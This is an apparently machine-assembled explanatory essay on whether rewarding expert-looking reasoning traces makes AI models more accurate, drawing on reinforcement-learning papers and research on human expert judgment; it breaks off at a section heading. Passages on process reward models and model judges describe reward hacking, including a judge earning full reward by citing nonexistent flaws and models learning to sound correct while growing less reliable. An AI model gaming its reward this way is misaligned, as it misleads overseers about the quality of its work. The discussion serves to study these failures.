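# Does rewarding expert-looking reasoning make AI systems more accurate?

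## What counts as good reasoning, and what the claim assumes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace can be a line of arithmetic or thousands of words of false starts and corrections. Developers teach models to work this way largely through reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Developers can base the reward on whether the answer is right. They can also base it on whether a person or another model rates the reasoning in the trace as good.

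Rewarding the reasoning is appealing because good reasoning should lead to right answers, and checking each step shows where a mistake was made. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that rewarding each correct step worked better than rewarding the final answer on a set of mathematics problems, and argued that it also steers a model towards reasoning that people endorse. It added that nobody knew how far the result would apply beyond mathematics. Research on people gives some reason for doubt, since experts often reason more richly than novices without predicting much better (the process-performance paradox).

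### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one training loop in full. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received a question and an instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It wrote 16 responses to each question, which differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. A program then set each response's reward by comparing the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems, or by running the code against tests for programming problems. Responses that used the markers properly received a further reward.

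What counts next is how each response did against the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) come from the rewards of all the responses to that question. A response that beat the group average has a positive advantage. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the words of such a response become a little more probable, and the words of a below-average response a little less. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Then the loop starts again with new questions, 32 at a time, for 10,400 rounds.

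Nothing in this loop depends on what the trace contains, apart from the markers. Still, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

DeepSeek's main reward was an outcome reward, one that depends only on whether the final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains the attraction: for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate the right path, but a program can check where a path ended. (Some writers use the word "outcome" more loosely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) applies the term "outcome reward model" to any model that grades a whole response at once, even if the grade reflects human preference.)

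An outcome reward gives one number for the whole response, so it can't show which step caused a failure. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook (Bista, 2026), gives the example of a solution of 200 words or word fragments that ends in a wrong answer. Training on that reward makes the sound steps less likely along with the faulty one.

A process reward depends on the steps of the trace. It usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), which developers train to score each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the research behind OpenAI's announcement, collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions from people hired to label them. A PRM trained on these labels estimated, after each step, the probability that the step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so a single bad step was enough to make it low.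 Three steps at 0.95 each give 0.86, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the solution scores 0.09.

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used one to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. The rubric gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. They had trained the judge to match human experts' scores, but found that a judge, too, could be right for bad reasons. It could earn full reward on a bad proof by giving the correct score while citing flaws that did not exist. They therefore trained a second judge to check whether the flaws cited by the first were real.

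A reasoning score is the number a person, a PRM or a model judge gives to written reasoning for its quality. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that PRMs are learned models, so they can be biased, and that they invite reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. DeepSeek left learned reward models out of its training on reasoning tasks for this reason.

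### Four meanings of a good process

When people talk about rewarding a good process, they can mean at least four things by "good". A simple problem shows how these differ. A recipe for four people needs 300 grams of flour, and a model is asked how much six people need. The answer is 450 grams. Suppose the model writes four responses.

- The sound response: "300 ÷ 4 = 75. 75 × 6 = 450. Answer: 450 g."
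- The lucky response: "Assuming the recipe scales linearly, the quantity per person is 300 ÷ 4 = 70 g. Six people therefore require 70 × 6 = 450 g."
- The fluent response: "Flour scales in proportion to the number of people, so the first thing to find is the amount for one person, 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g. Six people need 75 × 6 = 440 g. As a check, the result should lie between 300 g and 600 g, and it does."
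- The bare response: "450 g."

A process may be good because each step is correct. The sound response meets this standard. The lucky response fails because both its steps are wrong, even though the second error cancels the first, and the fluent response fails because one of its three steps is false. The bare response is harder to judge because it makes a true statement without supporting it. Graders differ on how to treat missing support. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a checker whose labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, a standard test of error-finding, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

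A process may also be good because each step raises the chance of a right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* for judging steps this way rather than by whether they are correct. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of solving the flour problem before it writes any steps (the figures are invented). After "75 g per person" the chance rises to 95%, a gain of 0.15, and after "450 g" it rises to 100%, a gain of 0.05. In the lucky response, the chance falls to 10% after "70 g per person", a loss of 0.70, then rises to 100% after the false multiplication, a gain of 0.90. The false step therefore has the largest gain of any step in the four responses. Setlur and colleagues accept this kind of consequence, saying that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer.

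Both sets of gains add up to 0.20 because the sum is always the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting chance, so adding up the progress over a whole response amounts to grading the answer. Similarly, Setlur and colleagues point out that if the chances come from the model being trained, the progress reward produces the same update as the outcome reward alone. They therefore estimate the chances with a second model, the prover, which must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very strong prover would correct the error 300 ÷ 4 = 70 and still reach the right answer, so the bad step would look harmless.

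Correctness and progress are easy to confuse in practice. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to label steps without human labor. A model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step is labeled correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. A wrong step such as "70 g per person" is therefore labeled correct even if only one attempt recovers from it.

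Reasoning can also count as good if it follows expert practice. A mathematics teacher might recommend finding the amount for one person, scaling it up and checking the size of the result. The fluent response does all of this. The sound and lucky responses leave out the check, and the bare response shows no method. This sense of "good" matters most where nobody can verify steps one by one, as in political forecasting. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, gave forecasters guidelines, which they likened to the best-practice guidelines that trainee physicians receive. One guideline was to look for comparison classes, which are past cases that show how often a kind of event happens. The researchers evaluated some forecasters on how they reached their judgments (process accountability) and others on how the judgments turned out (outcome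 accountability).

Finally, the reasoning may look expert, meaning that its steps have the features a judge associates with expertise, whether or not they are sound. A judge who redoes the sums will rank the sound response first, but one who goes by style will prefer the fluent response, because it states a principle and includes a check. That second judge may well also rank the lucky response above the sound one, because the sound one is curt.

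| Response | Answer | Steps are correct | Steps raise the chance of a right answer (total) | Steps follow expert practice | Steps look expert to a hasty judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | right | 1st | 1st (tie) | 2nd (tie) | 3rd |
| Lucky | right | 3rd | 1st (tie) | 2nd (tie) | 2nd |
| Fluent | wrong | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| Bare | right | no steps to rate | 1st (tie) | 4th | 4th |

Real graders tend to mix these senses, so a high score can reflect several different virtues. Lightman and colleagues asked for a positive label if a step was "correct and reasonable" and allowed a neutral one for a poor suggestion that was still technically valid, so their labels reflected progress as well as correctness. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step must be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to its context and insightful, and a true but redundant step gets only a middling label.

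The choice of criterion affects what a model learns. If the four responses receive an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the advantage formula gives +0.58 to the sound, lucky and bare responses and −1.73 to the fluent one. Training then reinforces the lucky arithmetic as strongly as the sound arithmetic. This also happens in real training. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a small model trained with outcome rewards scored much lower on AIME problems when an answer counted only if the reasoning behind it was sound.

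If the hasty judge sets the reward, it might score the sound response 0.7, the lucky one 0.8, the fluent one 0.9 and the bare one 0.1. The advantages become +0.24, +0.56, +0.88 and −1.69. Training then most strongly reinforces the fluent response, which has the only wrong answer, and most strongly penalizes the bare one, which is right. Bista warns that a model rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

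### The claim as an argument

The claim that rewarding expert-looking reasoning makes AI systems more accurate rests on three premises.

1. A judge can tell sound reasoning from reasoning that looks sound.
2. Better-rated reasoning goes with more accurate answers.
3. Rewarding the rating raises accuracy.

The first premise, which concerns only the judge, is not trivially true. Shao and colleagues report that models trained only on final answers often judged invalid proofs to be valid, including proofs with obvious logical flaws.

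Even if the judge is excellent, the second premise can fail, because sound reasoning does not always settle the answer. A forecaster may reason flawlessly from the evidence available in June and still be wrong about what happens in October. A cruder forecaster who always predicts the status quo may do as well or better. The responses may also all be about equally sound. Even a perfect judge then has little basis for separating them, and something other than the soundness of the reasoning makes some answers right and others wrong.

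The third premise also does not follow from the second. A correlation between ratings and accuracy describes reasoning that people or models wrote before anyone rewarded them for the rating, and the reward changes what they write. Chang and colleagues looked for habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years of their forecasting tournament, and one was the number of web links in a forecaster's written explanations. Links presumably went with accuracy because people who had done research had links to give, but someone can add links to raise a score without doing more research. The researchers included links in their score for good process but kept the exact formula from the forecasters.

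Training for a quality that readers like can reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning traces, so DeepSeek trained its successor with an added reward for keeping to one language. The traces became more readable, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports a slight loss of performance.

The difference between these premises is easy to overlook in experiments on AI. Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem, then selected the one that the reward model scored highest. They did not train the solution-writing model on the scores, so their experiment tested whether high scores go with right answers, but not what happens when a model is trained to write solutions that score highly.

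Later premises can also be true when an earlier one is false. A judge who rated texts only by how many statistics they contained would be very bad at telling sound reasoning from its imitation, but the ratings would still correlate with accuracy if most people who quote figures have looked them up. Rewarding steps might also help a model learn simply because it gives feedback on each step, while an outcome reward gives feedback only once, at the end.

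### Measuring accuracy and its link to ratings

Testing the second premise takes a measure of accuracy. For the flour problem this is simple, since the answer is right or wrong. A forecast such as "75% likely" is neither. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that has since become standard. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference; then add up the squares. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain 75% has also given dry weather 25%, so if it rains the score is

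$$(0.75 - 1)^2 + (0.25 - 0)^2 = 0.125$$

On this scale, a perfect forecast scores 0 and a certain but wrong one scores 2. For yes-or-no questions, many researchers now count only the first square, which gives 0.0625 for the same forecast and a scale from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues use the 0-to-2 scale. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, use the 0-to-1 scale, as does *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of AI forecasters. The difference matters when comparing studies, because answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale and 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. An average of 0.3 is therefore better than always answering 50% on the 0-to-2 scale, but worse on the 0-to-1 scale.

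Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that rain is 75% likely and reports 75%, the expected score on the short scale is 0.1875. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse. But the score for any single forecast still depends partly on luck. Even when 75% is the correct probability, it doesn't rain one time in four, and the forecast then scores 0.5625.

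Researchers usually express the link between ratings and accuracy as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two quantities rise together in a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The correlation between a reasoning score and the accuracy of the answers is called the score's validity. A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast, so researchers often flip the sign so that a positive r means better-rated reasoning went with better forecasts.

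Results from Karvetski and colleagues suggest how strong the link between reasoning and accuracy might realistically be. They had a language model rate forecasters' written explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, and combined the ratings into one score. Its correlation with accuracy was .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters over a whole season, where much of the luck averages out. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line relation with the reasoning score accounts for, which is about 4% for single forecasts and 26% for forecasters. If both quantities followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen forecasts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. For two randomly chosen forecasters, the figure would be 67%.

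## Why experts who reason richly often predict poorly

Experts are a good place to look for a link between better-rated reasoning and more accurate answers, because they have the knowledge that a judge of reasoning looks for. Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with outcomes since the 1950s, and in many fields the experts have done badly. *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) opens with a hypothetical case in which a fatal disease has no cure, but an expensive drug can keep patients alive. Congress decides to give the drug to the people whose lives it can extend longest, and only a few specialists can predict who those people are. Whether to trust the specialists depends on how well they predict, which is separate from how much they know.

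According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of their chapter, Camerer and Johnson count as an expert anyone who has experience making predictions in a field and some professional or social credentials. This definition deliberately leaves out accuracy. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) reserve the word for people whose knowledge leads to superior performance that they can repeat. An astrologer, they point out, can reason consistently and even eloquently about the stars and human behavior without predicting anything. By their definition, someone who predicts no better than a novice is not an expert. Camerer and Johnson's definition is more useful here because someone who grades reasoning before the outcome is known can see knowledge and credentials but not yet accuracy.

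### Experience, confidence and accuracy

Camerer and Johnson concluded that in some fields training improves prediction but further experience on the job does not. Hambrick reports that in some kinds of clinical assessment, professionals and graduate students both predict better than novices, but the professionals do no better than the graduate students. Full-time radiologists likewise do no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs.

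More information about a case can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, Oskamp (1965) gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, the life story of a real patient in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Each question had five options, so guessing would have given 20% accuracy. From the first installment to the last, the judges' average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy went from 26% to 28%.

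Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes the best-known test of expert forecasters, a project on political predictions that ran for almost 20 years. Collins explains its design in *Expert Political judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election, and each expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock scored calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and discrimination (whether the expert gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what did not). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. They beat a group of undergraduates but barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a 33% chance. Neither years of experience nor working on their own specialty made a difference.

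The better forecasters did reason differently from the worse ones. Tetlock called experts who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas foxes. Foxes did better on both scores and changed their minds more readily. When an outcome surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as they should have under the laws of probability, and hedgehogs about 19%. If the correct change was from 30% to 80%, a typical fox would have gone to about 60% and a typical hedgehog to about 40%. This link between reasoning and accuracy fits the modest correlations that Karvetski and colleagues found in forecasters' explanations. But a hedgehog can write as rich an argument as any fox, and perhaps a more impressive one.

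### What experts do with the evidence

Researchers have studied how experts reach their judgments by asking them to think aloud while they work. The transcripts, called verbal protocols, are the nearest human equivalent of a reasoning trace. A statistical formula uses the same pieces of evidence, or cues, in every case, but Hambrick reports that experts vary which cues they use and how they combine them, and that they seem to use fewer cues than novices do. Experts concentrate on the cues they consider most informative, some of which may have little to do with the outcome.

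Larrick and Feiler see no consensus on how many cues experts use. They report that think-aloud studies typically show experts considering more and better cues than novices, seeing a deeper structure in the problem and giving a more coherent explanation. In both accounts, experts are selective and fit their reasoning to the case. Readers are likely to admire the same qualities in a written rationale.

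Much of this fitting takes the form of configural rules, in which the effect of one cue depends on the level of another. In Camerer and Johnson's example, a graduate admissions committee considers applicants who have both good grades and good scores on the GRE, an entrance test. In practice such a rule often has cutoffs, such as a grade average above 3.0 and a test score above 1200. Good grades then help only if the test score is also high enough. A linear rule instead multiplies each cue by a fixed weight and adds the results, so strength on one cue can make up for weakness on another.

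In their other example, a woman hallucinated a raven perched beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". A clinical psychologist concluded that in her fantasy she would die like Poe's Lenore, or at least go away, and leave her husband alone. Neither cue would have led to this conclusion without the other, since a raven by itself could mean many things and plenty of people know the poem.

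Experts like rules of this kind partly because a cutoff spares them from deciding exactly how much each cue should count. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, add that people find trade-offs hard intellectually and emotionally, and struggle to apply a linear rule to more than about three cues. Configural rules also make better stories. The psychologist's reading of the raven has characters and a motive. A weighted sum would not explain anything, and nobody could say what weight "raven" should have in it.

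The rules are also flexible, which is one reason they go wrong. Six cues can form 15 pairs, so an expert has 15 possible interactions with which to explain a surprising case after the fact. Suppose each pair has a 5% chance of fitting the case by luck. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one pair fits is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. The expert may then apply the resulting rule to new cases, where there is no reason to expect it to hold. Cutoffs also make predictions worse, because they discard information. The admissions rule passes an applicant with a 3.1 average and a test score of 1210 but fails one with a 4.0 and a score of 1190, although almost any sensible weighting would rank the second applicant higher.

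Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began the modern comparison of experts with formulas, once predicted that a linear formula would beat a novice clinician but lose to a skilled one. He thought the skilled clinician's configural reasoning, or sense of how cues combine, would more than make up for unreliability and badly chosen weights.

In *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, Ganzach (1997) reanalyzed data that Meehl had collected in the 1950s. Thirteen staff psychologists and 16 trainees had each rated how likely the same 861 patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patients' scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Ganzach tested for configural judgment by looking at the spread of each patient's scores. For example, a patient with two moderate scores can have the same average as a patient with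 one alarming score and one low one. A judge who follows a linear rule with equal weights rates them the same, while a judge who gives extra weight to the worst sign rates the second patient as sicker.

Both groups gave extra weight to the worst signs, but the staff did so more strongly. The average effect of spread was .162 for the staff and .105 for the trainees. The staff's more intricate strategy barely improved their accuracy, since their judgments correlated .285 with the hospital diagnosis and the trainees' correlated .281. Ganzach attributes the extra weight to professional training, which directs clinicians' attention toward illness. He cautions that the questionnaire predicted the diagnosis only weakly, so no strategy could have made much difference, and that his test of whether the extra weight was justified had less than a 10% chance of detecting a real effect.

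### Experts against formulas

Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that formulas led to better decisions than people did. Later reviews, summarized in Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), cover much more evidence. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 medical and psychological studies and found that formulas were usually at least as accurate as people, though people were more accurate in a few.

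*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) sets two conditions for a fair comparison between experts and formulas, which Hambrick (1998) also explains. The expert and the formula must have the same data about each case, and researchers must test the formula on cases they didn't use to build it. Testing it on the original cases would inflate its measured accuracy, because the formula partly fits chance patterns in them.

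One of their examples is Lewis Goldberg's rule for telling psychosis from neurosis, the same task that Ganzach studied. The rule adds three scores from the questionnaire, subtracts two others and compares the result with a fixed cutoff. It was right 70% of the time, and the human judges were right 62% of the time. The judges were still less accurate than the rule after extensive practice.

In another example, pathologists examined tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated the tissue on nine features and predicted how the disease would progress. A formula that combined the same ratings predicted survival better than they did, so the ratings contained useful information that the pathologists failed to use in their own predictions. A written rationale could have the same problem if each observation in it is relevant and correct but the conclusion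 gives them the wrong weights.

Hambrick's summary gives several reasons why people predict less accurately than formulas. People judge the same evidence differently on different occasions. They also come to trust cues with no predictive value, because they often never learn whether their predictions came true. Sometimes a prediction causes the outcome it predicted, and hindsight makes past events look more predictable than they were.

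According to Dawes and colleagues, clinicians are more accurate overall when they stick to a formula, because they see too many exceptions when they are free to override it. They accept that experts can sometimes beat a formula by spotting a rare fact. This is the standard defense of expert judgment, known as the broken-leg problem. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the movies tonight, but a person who knows that he broke his leg this morning will predict better. A rationale that singles out what is special about a case may deserve praise when the fact is as decisive as a broken leg, but most of the exceptions that experts notice don't justify overriding the formula.

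### Written analysis and a prediction market

Most of these experts gave ratings or numbers, but intelligence analysts write prose. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested how well their reports predict, using 41 that US intelligence professionals considered high quality. In each report, analysts from several agencies agreed on an in-depth assessment of what was driving events. The researchers drew 99 questions from these reports, such as whether two armed groups would clash before a given date.

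They also posted the questions on a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where participants traded shares in possible events using points instead of money. The price of a share served as the event's probability. The reports used phrases like "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. On average, these estimates were 0.416 away from the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), while the market's probabilities were 0.302 away.

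The market's fresher information doesn't seem to explain its lead over the reports. The questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, but when readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, the average error was still 0.394. The market's lead was also smaller on questions with longer delays.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected that the readers may have been reporting their own opinions. They had made their own forecasts just before reading each report, and these correlated .52 with the forecasts they then attributed to it. Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188 respectively on the 0-to-1 scale. The forecasts they attributed to the reports scored 0.252, about the same as answering 50%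 every time.

Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same event will correlate even if neither influences the other. Someone's guesses about next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto will correlate with those on a weather website, because both are higher in summer. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's opinions with what other readers attributed to the reports. That correlation averaged .26, compared with .43 when the opinions and attributions came from the same reader. They concluded that the readers' own opinions explained only about 12% of the variation.

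The reply answers the objection that the readers merely repeated themselves. The five readers did about as well on their own as the market did, so the reply does not show that markets beat individuals. Still, the forecasts people drew from careful, expert reports were worse than the ones they had made before reading them.

The probabilities in both the reports and the market were too high overall. Only about 18 of the 99 events occurred, according to the study's calibration figures, so giving every event a zero chance would have produced an average error of about 0.18, well below the market's. Nobody could have known in advance that so few events would occur, but the result suggests how rich analysis can mislead. A report that explains how a clash between two militias might spread gives the reader reasons to expect a clash, and it rarely gives equal space to the many ordinary reasons one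 might not happen.

The analysis may still have had value apart from its conclusions. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecasts in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate.

### The lens model

Psychologists have a way to work out where a judge's accuracy comes from. It goes back to Egon Brunswik, who compared judgment to looking through a lens. A person can't see the outcome directly, only cues that are related to it. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes the model as symmetrical, with the environment on one side and the person on the other. Researchers fit one linear formula that uses the cues to predict the outcome and another that uses the same cues to predict the person's judgment. Comparing the two gives the lens model equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used to combine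 five decades of studies:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes. It measures accuracy.
- $R_e$, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the formula fitted to them. It is 1 if a weighted sum of the cues settles the outcome, and 0 if such a sum is no help.
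- $R_s$, consistency, is the correlation between the person's judgments and the predictions of the formula fitted to those judgments.
- $G$, matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the person gives the cues the same relative weights as the environment does.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the person picks up something real that a linear formula misses, such as a true configural pattern or a cue that the researchers did not measure.

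Suppose an admissions officer predicts how well students will do. The cues are fairly informative ($R_e = 0.8$), the officer weights them almost correctly ($G = 0.9$) and applies the weights with moderate consistency ($R_s = 0.7$), but has no special insight ($C = 0$). The second half of the equation drops out, and accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.50$$

Now the officer starts to reason more richly, looking for telling combinations and treating more applicants as special cases. Suppose consistency falls to 0.5, while some of the new patterns are real, so that $C$ rises to 0.1. Accuracy becomes

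$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.87 = 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41$$

The officer's predictions have got worse even though the explanations have improved. To return to 0.50, the insight must offset a loss of 0.144, so $C$ would have to reach $0.144 / 0.52$, or about 0.28.

An officer who applies a configural rule in exactly the same way every day will still have a lower $R_s$, because no weighted sum can fully reproduce the rule. A low $R_s$ therefore does not prove that the officer is moody or careless. If the rule matches a real pattern, $C$ rises and can offset the loss in accuracy. If it doesn't, even a rule that sounds sensible makes the officer less accurate.

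Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 sets of judgments, from laboratory exercises to medical diagnosis. The averages show how often this kind of insight occurs.

| Judges | Accuracy ($r_a$) | Matching ($G$) | Predictability ($R_e$) | Consistency ($R_s$) | Unmodeled insight ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (259 sets) | .55 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 |
| Novices (200 sets) | .56 | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 |
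| Experts (27 sets) | .49 | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 |

The experts' $C$ of .17 is well above the novices' .03, so experts do seem to notice things that a linear formula misses, or to know things that the researchers did not measure. With the experts' other averages in the equation, this $C$ adds about .06 to their accuracy, but it is well short of the .28 that the admissions officer needed. However, the experts were no less consistent than the novices. The admissions officer example shows how rich reasoning can reduce accuracy, but inconsistency is not what held these experts back on average. They compared worst with the novices on matching, which means that they gave the cues less suitable weights.

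Even that comparison is not quite fair, because the experts faced less predictable tasks. After adjusting for predictability and $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but not reliably different in matching or accuracy. Adjusting for $C$ is debatable, since expertise may partly consist of insight that a linear formula misses. But the unadjusted difference in accuracy was not statistically reliable either.

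The equation also shows why a formula that imitates an expert can predict better than the expert. In a method called bootstrapping, researchers fit a linear formula to a person's past judgments, without using any information about what happened, and then apply it to new cases. The formula keeps the person's weights, good or bad, but applies them the same way every time. In the equation, $R_s$ becomes 1 and the term with $C$ disappears, which leaves $G R_e$. The admissions officer's formula would score $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, against the officer's own 0.50. At the original consistency of 0.7, the officer would need a $C$ above 0.50 to beat the formula.

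Goldberg built formulas of this kind for 29 clinicians and found that the formulas outperformed the clinicians. Dawes and colleagues attributed this to the formulas' perfect reliability. Across Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 sets, the formulas' estimated accuracy averaged .64, compared with .55 for the people.

For experts, however, the gap was only about .01, and the advantage of bootstrapping shrank as expertise grew. Kaufmann and Wittmann, who left out studies in which people received feedback, found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on expertise. Karelaia and Hogarth also caution that a formula should be tested on new cases, whereas their estimates come from the cases used to fit it. The safest reading is that experts' special insight roughly makes up for their lower consistency.

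### Where experts do excel

Some experts are exceptions to this pattern, which suggests that rich knowledge can help with prediction. Chess masters reliably beat weaker players. Weather forecasters are also very good. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had put the chance at 90%. Experienced firefighters look at a fire and consider what caused it and what may happen next, while novices attend to its color and heat.

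Researchers who admired experts and researchers who doubted them disagreed for years, partly because they had studied different jobs. Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus that has emerged since the 1990s, citing Shanteau (1992) and Kahneman and Klein (2009) among others. It holds that genuine expertise can develop where the task is regular enough to predict and people get prompt, clear feedback on their judgments. A weather forecaster sees familiar patterns of pressure and wind and learns within a day whether it rained. A political forecaster faces situations with few close precedents and may wait years for an ambiguous result. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was right.

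Within one profession, some questions meet these conditions and others don't. A financial analyst can become good at estimating what a company's stock should be worth today, because a few standard cues largely determine it. The same analyst can't reliably predict how the price will change, because the current price already reflects the available information. The analyst could give equally learned explanations for both answers, but only the valuation would deserve much trust. Shanteau found that experts and novices differ least in predicting human behavior, which has many hidden causes.

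In fields where experts do excel, their reasoning doesn't always look rich. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, they considered fewer but better moves than novices did. Their advantage came from recognizing positions. After a brief look at a board, they could recall a position from a real game, but they recalled randomly placed pieces no better than anyone else.

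Spelling out all the evidence can even make experts less accurate. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), whose work Larrick and Feiler describe, asked doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Some doctors first read a list of all the signs visible in the picture. The list made junior doctors more accurate, presumably because it included signs they would have missed. It made experienced doctors less accurate, although everything on it was true, because they already had a way of finding the signs that mattered and the list added irrelevant ones. A grader who rewarded thorough coverage of the evidence would have favored an approach that made the experienced doctors less accurate.

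Prompt feedback helps surprisingly little when the task is noisy. Karelaia and Hogarth looked at studies in which people practiced a judgment over an average of 103 trials. Accuracy rose from .41 to about .59. But telling people the outcome after each trial brought no detectable benefit over practice without it, and neither did telling them how they had been weighting the cues. Information about how the cues actually relate to the outcome helped most clearly, though it improved people's use of the cues more reliably than their final accuracy. In a noisy task a sound judgment often turns out wrong, so a single result is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it.

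An AI system can get far more practice than these people did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero attempted questions more than five million times during training. That much repetition can average out a lot of luck if there is a pattern to find.

Some AI tasks clearly meet both conditions. Math problems with known answers and programs with good tests are regular, and a computer can check the results at once. Proofs are just as regular, but unless software can check a proof, the feedback comes from a judge, who may be wrong. Medical diagnosis is often predictable from a limited set of cues, as Larrick and Feiler note, but emergency room doctors seldom learn the full consequences of their decisions. A developer could partly make up for this missing feedback by training a model on cases with confirmed diagnoses.

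Political forecasting can meet one condition without the other. Developers can train a model on questions about past events, so that it gets feedback immediately instead of years later, but this does not make the events more predictable. Advice on long-term policy or business strategy usually meets neither condition, because situations rarely repeat and nobody learns what would have happened under different advice. Developers have the most reason to reward such advice for looking expert, because they have no answers to check it against, yet this is where human experts' reasoning has been the least reliable guide to their accuracy.

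## Can a judge tell sound reasoning from reasoning that looks sound?

When nobody knows the right answer yet, a judge can assess only the written reasoning. The score is useful only if it is both reliable and discriminating. It is reliable if different judges, or the same judge on different days, give the same text the same score. It is discriminating if sound reasoning scores higher than flawed reasoning. Judges can easily agree without discriminating. For example, ten hasty graders who all judged by style would agree perfectly about the four flour responses and rank the one with the wrong answer first.

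### How far people agree

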